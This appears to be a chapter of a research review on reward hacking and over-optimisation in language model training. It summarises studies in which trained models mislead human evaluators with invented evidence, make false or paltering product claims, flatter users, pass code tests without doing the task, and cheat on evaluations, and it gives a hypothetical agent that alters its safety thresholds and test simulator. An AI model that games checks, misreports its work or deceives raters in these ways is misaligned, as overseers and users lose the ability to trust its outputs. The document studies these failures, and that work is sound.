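Over a long task, a model's behaviour can diverge far from the pretrained model's even if it diverges very little at each step. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, so Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total divergence instead of the average per token.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simulator of diabetes treatment whose proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A program could give slightly less insulin each time. Every dose would look normal, but the patient's blood sugar could still end up far outside the healthy range.

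They therefore penalised changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a program reaches each situation and what it does there. They also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability much more heavily. The table shows the true reward in four tasks. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Starting behaviour | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
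|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never arrived. Every kind of penalty prevented the worst of these failures. But in the pandemic and insulin tasks, the ordinary penalty on actions barely improved on the starting behaviour.

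For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, and the difference between KL and χ² was small compared with the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use. Such training is now common, so their results for the other three tasks may be more relevant than the chatbot result.

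### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in behaviour they have seen. They therefore require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, r, over the starting model's behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers the true reward below its starting level, so training that leaves the true reward unchanged doesn't count.

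Let Δs and Δq be the changes in average apparent and actual quality, each in standard deviations of the starting model's outputs. Then

Δq ≥ [Δs − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

Here χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new model's outputs. The bound holds for any pattern of errors, as long as the correlation is r and the new model produces only outputs that the starting model can also produce.

For best-of-n sampling, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The table applies the bound to normally distributed scores.

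| Draws n | Gain in apparent quality | Guaranteed gain in quality, r = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain in quality, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.77 | none | 0.66 |
| 50 | 2.25 | none | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | none | none |

"None" means only that the correlation can't rule out a loss of quality. If apparent and actual quality were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 draws would gain about 2.3 standard deviations of actual quality. But even a strong correlation can't guarantee against a loss beyond about 50 draws, or 3 nats, and developers often optimise harder than that.

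The correlation is also difficult to measure. In the million-sentence example, suppose that actual quality equals the reward for every ordinary sentence and is 0 for the faulty one. A sample of 10,000 sentences has a 99% chance of missing the faulty sentence, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1. The true correlation is about 0.28, because one enormous error accounts for most of the variation in reward. A reward model trained on the starting model's answers probably has the required positive correlation, but a developer who estimates r from a sample may use a penalty that is far too weak.

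### Limiting how much any output can gain

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter limit, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the starting model's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction f, and samples from those in their original proportions. In the million-sentence example, a filter that keeps only rewards above 99 is a quantilizer with f = 1%.

The quantilizer can make no output more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model causes some harm at an average rate h, the quantilizer causes it at a rate of at most h/f, even if the proxy gives the most harmful outputs the highest scores. With f at 1%, a silent teacher that appeared in one conversation in 22,000 could appear in at most one in 220. Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely, but a KL penalty sets no fixed limit.

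This protection requires serious faults to be much rarer than f in the starting model, but it doesn't require light-tailed errors or a known correlation. If the starting model writes a convincing falsehood in 2% of its answers and the proxy scores these highest, a quantilizer with f at 1% could return only these falsehoods. Sampling at that f also takes about 100 draws for each output kept. Reinforcement learning avoids these extra draws, but ordinary penalised training doesn't enforce the ceiling.

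### When there are too many outcomes to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how much information a proxy must contain to remain safe when fully optimised. They study agents rewarded for outcomes in the world, such as a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. If the agent is rewarded for reducing power cuts, and safety shutdowns cause most of them, it might loosen the thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alter the simulator that tests its code. The designer can forbid either trick once somebody has thought of it, but there may be too many others to list.

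Their main theorem says that a safe proxy needs at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that depends on how good the results must be and how bad they would be if the agent optimised an arbitrary reward. Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, the designer needs an average of 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary reward gives about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. It needs so many because the designer can't know which safe outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so has to identify a great many. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so even 300,000 comparisons, the most that Aouad and colleagues used, would be far too few.

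The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about any other. Supporters of pretraining have more reason to reject this assumption than any other, because a reward model built on a language model can generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward and argue that generalisation probably won't solve the problem. But their argument assumes that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, so are all the others, whereas people can often achieve the same goal another way when one way fails. For a single written answer to a known prompt, the model can produce any text, so p is 1 and the bound falls to about 4 bits.

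Current systems also don't optimise fully. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if a KL penalty limits optimisation by the right amount. Their starting point is a policy that knows nothing about its environment, like an untrained network, and is harmless because it can't do anything competently. A pretrained language model already has many abilities, including some harmful ones, so staying close to it gives less assurance.

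The proof doesn't give developers a way to find the right amount of optimisation. Under the rule proposed by Aouad and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional divergence. Developers also may not all use a KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models had been trained with one, but in 2026 Marklund and colleagues wrote only that developers often use one.

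## What training on human approval does to human judgement

In experiments on over-optimisation, researchers usually score a model's answers and take the grader's accuracy for granted. But a grader's accuracy depends on which answers they grade. If training removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss, the same people will misjudge a larger share of the new answers, even if they are as careful as before.

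The key measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts as right. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 350 work. A grader accepts 280 of the working programs and 195 of the 650 faulty ones, a false-positive rate of 30%. Of the 475 programs she accepts, 59% work. After training, the model still writes 350 working programs and she still accepts 280 of them, but she now accepts 312 of the faulty ones (48%). The number of programs she misjudges, including working ones she rejects, rises from 265 to 382. Her approval rate rises from 47.5% to 59.2%, while the share of accepted programs that work falls from 59% to 47%.

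### Judging against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with human evaluators. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They reduced the options for each question to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of difficult problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

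The researchers used three substitutes for human verdicts during training. For question answering, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. Another learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote, on average, only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

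The researchers then sampled 250 problems for each task and had people judge the outputs without knowing which model had written them. For question answering, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

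| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. The false-positive rates cover only problems that both models got wrong, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain why they rose.

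The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three cases, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result either. The evaluators also didn't make less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsense, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and made up plausible statistics, much like the invented citations that Doomimir predicted. In programming, the trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests,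 which the programs often passed. One evaluator accepted a faulty program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

### Rewarding correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed all their tests. Evaluators then judged these models' outputs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards.

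This comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. If further training of any kind made wrong answers more convincing, the control should have shown a similar increase. It didn't, so most of the increase in the main experiment must come from what the imperfect rewards failed to penalise.

For question answering, however, the control changed two things at once, because the correct-answer reward depended only on which of the two answers the model chose and ignored the argument. The resulting arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. We therefore can't infer from the control what would happen if a reward favoured arguments that were both sound and persuasive. The programming result is easier to interpret because the program is the whole output. Evaluators became more confident in that task, and their confidence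 matched their accuracy better.

The control also shows that a developer who chose between the models by approval alone would have picked the wrong ones. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points for models that had hardly improved, but by little or nothing for models that had improved.

The experiment was limited to two models of about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, and to evaluators with similar skills. The evaluators reported only whether they thought an output was correct and how confident they were. With an hour per program instead of ten minutes, they might have caught many of the errors.

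### A dispute about the missing story

The most serious objection to the question-answering results comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on those results. They examined the code and found that the reward models' input never included the story the questions were about, so the models could score how good an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story.

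The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that they didn't in 86% to 89% of cases. If a model usually can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise it, the model can learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

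Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the grader, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to 50%. When they withheld the full story again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell during training.

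Chandna and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls, so they say that reward hacking had disappeared even without the full story. But a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to persuade. Only a test with human evaluators could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. Their results show that the original failure depended heavily on missing information, but not what happened to the false-positive rate.

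The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They argued that real graders often don't have time to check a long article, and that many companies cut long texts to save computing power. This is partly persuasive, but the paper had described its method as standard practice and hadn't mentioned these restrictions. One reader of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, concluded that the finding now amounted only to a warning that faulty RLHF might produce a misleading model.

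In the control, training on true correctness did improve the answers. This is a partial defence, because the model could learn something about the task when rewarded for correct answers, presumably from the same shortened stories. The criticism also weakens the programming result less. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

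### Satisfied customers and missing features

The same problem is simpler to study in a shopping assistant, because the researcher controls what the assistant knows. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that had already been trained with rewards for immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the assistant has information that confirms the cheapest product has the feature, confirms it doesn't, or leaves this unknown. The researchers made 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

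| What the assistant's information says | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three kinds of scenario are equally common, we can calculate from these figures how often a "yes" was justified. Before training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it supported about 39%, barely above the 33% for an assistant that always said yes. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the responses received the highest satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase.

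Liang and colleagues also tested whether the assistant had become confused about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its answer as its internal belief, p. They then compared p with what the assistant told customers, coded as y = 1 for a claim that the feature was present and y = 0 for a claim that it wasn't. Their Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of speech that is indifferent to truth, is

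BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An assistant whose claims follow its beliefs scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs, because the formula ignores the sign of r. An assistant whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. Training raised the index by 0.285. The assistant's beliefs hadn't become much less accurate, but its claims depended on them less.

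The customers also made worse decisions. In a regression on the value of what they chose, paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, lowered that value by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards. A fund adviser who mentions strong past returns but leaves out the risks is paltering. This is hard for a rater to catch because every statement is true.

The effects were much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the frequency of paltering, vague wording, empty rhetoric and unsupported claims rose by 8% to 10%. An AI judge labelled the responses and matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but people agreed poorly about what belonged in these categories. The shopping results are more convincing because claims could be checked against the product information. However, the model could earn its reward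 by satisfying the customer before the product arrived, so these results may overstate the effect of training when raters have time to find out whether the claims were true.

### Competing for an audience

Companies and campaigns want approval for commercial or political reasons, even if no AI developer asks for it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 people choosing between two messages. The two models learned to imitate the messages that the majority preferred. In the version shown below, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

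This method is gentler than most reward training, because the model only imitates the better of two of its own outputs. El and Zou also told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared each message with the product description, biography or news article it was based on.

| Task and fault | Model | Votes gained over the untrained model (points above 50%) | Messages with the fault, before | After |
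|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, but it started very low and stayed below Llama's starting rate. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches out of 1,024. In one example, a pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

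Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so competition for approval doesn't always reduce accuracy. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation didn't rise on average.

Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou didn't ask these people to spot false claims, so the experiment doesn't measure their error rate. It suggests that pitches that win over a simulated audience can also persuade people. El and Zou point out that real users might know enough to penalise made-up claims, which could make training on their feedback safer.

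### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this kind occurred in ChatGPT, a product with a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

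OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a statement a few days earlier, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

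Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this trial was a poor safeguard because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had used as a reward signal.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

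The episode is good evidence that approval can lead a developer to release a worse model, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for approval, accuracy or users' errors before and after the update. Nor did it report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users, who rate answers to their own questions, and paid annotators, who rate answers to other people's. They accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading systems, but think this is much less certain for annotators' feedback. Users have an obvious reason to reward an answer that agrees with them.

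### Helping the people who judge

If raters misjudge answers because they know too little, developers could give them more information. The strongest support for this is the repeated QuALITY experiment, in which accuracy rose well above chance only with the full story. But the researchers gave the story to the model as well as the grader, and the grader was a reward model, so the result doesn't show how much a better-informed person would have reduced false positives. The benefit is easier to predict in Liang's shop, where a rater with the product information would catch every unsupported claim about a feature. Such a rater might still miss paltering, because it depends on what the assistant leaves out.

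Raters could also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. *RLHS*, an earlier paper by Liang and other researchers, simulates this hindsight during training. This approach is better suited to purchases, which a customer can regret within a week, than to advice whose effects take years to appear.

Wen and colleagues list several forms of AI assistance for raters: breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques and staging debates between models. More test cases should help raters judge programs. If a faulty program fails one test in ten, it passes three randomly chosen tests 73% of the time but thirty only 4% of the time. However, a program trained to pass easy tests may fail only on hard ones, in which case thirty easy tests are hardly better than three. A tool that marks which quotations appear in a passage would expose invented evidence, but not a misleading choice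 of real quotations.

The evidence on debate is mixed. Parrish and colleagues concluded in 2022 that two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues noted that most work on assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They tested one automatic aid, a probe meant to detect signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the models from Wen and colleagues' own experiment.

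A tool that lowers the false-positive rate on today's outputs may not keep it low once developers train on the verdicts of assisted raters, because the model can learn to make the mistakes those raters still miss. A proper test would train one model on assisted verdicts and another on unassisted ones, then compare how often raters accept each model's wrong answers. Raters should have the same kind of assistance when judging both models, so that any difference reflects the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions that connect biases in preference data to changes in a model's behaviour, which could help developers audit their data before training.

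The remaining proposal is to have raters judge answers by written principles. The developer asks which answer better follows a stated rule, such as not claiming anything the source doesn't support, rather than which one the rater likes. This could reduce the reward for flattery, because a rater may enjoy an answer and still see that it breaks the rule. The GPT-4o episode shows that having a rule isn't enough. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company considered agreement with it when designing rewards. In El and Zou's experiment, models made false claims despite an instruction to be truthful. Neither case tested raters who judged by written principles, so neither gives a false-positive rate for them. A rule against unsupported claims can only help if the rater has the source and enough time to read it.

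## Whether automatically checked rewards close the gap

A program that compares an answer with a known solution isn't affected by time pressure or a confident tone, so automatically checked rewards avoid many of the mistakes human graders make. They can also make good-looking outputs more reliable than the human writing a model learned from, because a model trained on checks of its answers isn't limited to the accuracy of its sources, as a perfect imitator would be.

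In the earlier example of numbers listed with their prime factors, a base model may write lines that all look right although only 1% of them are. A program can check that the two factors in each line are prime and that their product matches the number, then give a reward of 1 if the line passes and 0 if it doesn't. Without the test for primes, the model could earn the reward by writing 1 times the number itself. If the numbers are small enough for the model to learn to factor them, training might raise the share of correct lines to 90%. The lines would look the same as before, but most of them would now be right.

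Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on a reward of this kind, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The same training on mathematics problems raised accuracy from 56.1% to 72.9%. Wen and colleagues' models also became more accurate when the reward was true correctness. By contrast, the chatbot that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on a reward model, also without this penalty, got worse.

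Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, which base models don't always follow. The improvement was also mostly limited to the dataset whose answers were checked during training. The model trained on HotpotQA averaged 53.9% on six other question sets, barely above its 53.3% before training.

### Recognising a good answer and writing one

Checks are useful because recognising a solution is often easier than finding one. For instance, multiplying two primes is much quicker than factoring their product. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain a puzzle about learning from preferences.

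Developers can train a language model on graders' choices directly, as in DPO, or through a reward model. Using a reward model shouldn't have any advantage, because it can't contain more information about the graders than their choices did, and the language model's new answers add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same result if training is ideal and the language model and reward model can represent the same rewards.

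In practice, training through a reward model works better than DPO alone. The researchers trained models on the Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare the results with human summaries. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that a model with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of comparisons after DPO and 52.2% after a second pass over the same data. The researchers also fitted a reward model to the same choices and had the DPO model write 25 new summaries for each post. Training the DPO model to prefer the summary that the reward model ranked highest over the one it ranked lowest raised the win rate to 59.3% without any new human judgements.

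The proposed explanation is that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the skill of writing one, so a model can learn the rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that do well by some simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summary-writing model picked summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the summary-writing model.

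The researchers then tried two tasks in which checking a summary should be little or no easier than writing one. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so choosing one was about as hard as judging one, and the extra round of training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the score was the overlap with a hidden human summary. Judging a summary would require knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The extra round didn't improve the average score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

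These experiments used learned reward models and an AI judge, so they show only that the approach makes summaries look better to GPT-4o, and the summaries might still fail a full check. A simple rule is also easier to satisfy in unintended ways. Choosing the best of 25 summaries is only about 2.3 nats of optimisation, and a small reward model's weaknesses may appear only with more optimisation, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The argument is strongest when the rule doesn't have to be learned from examples, as with multiplication.

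### Rewarding honest confidence

An ordinary checked reward encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues tried to correct this by having the model state a confidence, c, between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward is

reward = a − (c − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions.

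Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. The average of (c − a)² is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. The average reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

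Some similar rewards can favour deliberately wrong answers. If developers rewarded calibration alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, causes the same problem even if correct answers are also rewarded. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other scoring rules whose penalty has a suitable upper limit.

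The table shows their results for models trained on HotpotQA. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than chance).

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
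| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone made the answers better but left the reader no way to tell which ones were right. A calibration error of 0.37 is what we would expect from a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. On the other sets of questions, this training made calibration worse. The base model was also poorly calibrated when asked to state its confidence as a number, although base models are often well calibrated when researchers measure how often they repeat an answer.

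With the combined reward, accuracy stayed about the same and the model's stated confidence became informative. In mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing the reward helped more than changing the instructions. When the researchers told the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

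A separate program trained to predict whether the model's answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On the other datasets, its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on the combined reward. The latter still had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The experiments used only one size of model.

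This method teaches the model how confident to be that its answer will pass the check. For HotpotQA, passing means matching a known answer, which is nearly all a user wants from such a question. A programming model trained the same way on unit tests would learn to predict whether its code passes the tests, but the tests may cover only part of what users want.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is usable. In its first comparison, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. About 38% of the model's attempts passed the human developers' tests, which the model couldn't see.

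METR's staff then reviewed 15 pull requests, each for a different task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four had passed all the tests.

| Problem | In the 11 that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
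| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code did its main job, but other faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four passing pull requests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. With only four passing, these percentages are very rough. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the model worked with a basic set of tools.

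METR (2026) improved on this with a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and the maintainers weren't told who or what had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

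Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the problem. The result was similar when METR counted as accepted every pull request that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

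This seems to contradict the hope that a model's work is as good as human work that looks the same. All the human pull requests had passed the same tests, and maintainers accepted a larger share of them than of the models'. However, the human pull requests had already been reviewed and revised, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore warns against comparing the two directly. A fair comparison would use people's first drafts. METR also says that better instructions might solve many of the remaining problems.

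METR's comparisons measure how much the tests miss, but not how training on tests affects the qualities they miss. This distinction matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a model's pull requests pass their tests before training and 90% pass afterwards.

| | Pass the tests | Passing ones that are fit to merge | All pull requests that are fit to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 20% |
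| After, if other qualities stay the same | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| After, if they get somewhat worse | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| After, if they get much worse | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Training on the tests is worthwhile overall as long as at least about 22% of passing work is fit to merge. But in the third row, the developer has both a better model and a less reliable test. Users who learned to trust the old model's passing code would trust the new model's passing code too much.

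The history of the models in METR's study resembles the middle rows more than the last one. Maintainers accepted a larger share of the code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more code that passed the tests without doing its job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which unit tests don't measure. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference largely disappears when it counts only the leading model at each date. The models also differed in much more than their training on tests, so we can't isolate the effect of the reward from this trend.

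### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass a check without doing the task. Even in METR's first comparison, the model found the human solution online in several attempts, which METR excluded. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating so often that its results could not be measured meaningfully. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's new flagship.

METR (2026) tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored Sol's attempts to cheat.

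| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated, according to the trade publication R&D World.

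The comparison between the first and last rows matters most for the link between apparent and actual quality. Someone who relied on the score alone would put the time horizon at least 24 times higher than someone who looked at how the model had earned it. The usual rule may be too strict, because Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, or too lenient, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as success.

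The result shows that an automatic check can become much less informative as models get better at finding ways around it. Leaving out the suspicious attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The result can't show whether checked rewards taught Sol to cheat, since METR tested a finished model.

Wang and colleagues point out that in tasks with known answers, where the program checks only the final answer, training can encourage a model to guess that answer and write plausible reasoning to go with it. Even when the answer is right, the reasoning will mislead a reader who uses it to learn the method or to judge how far to trust the answer.

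### Work that is hard to check

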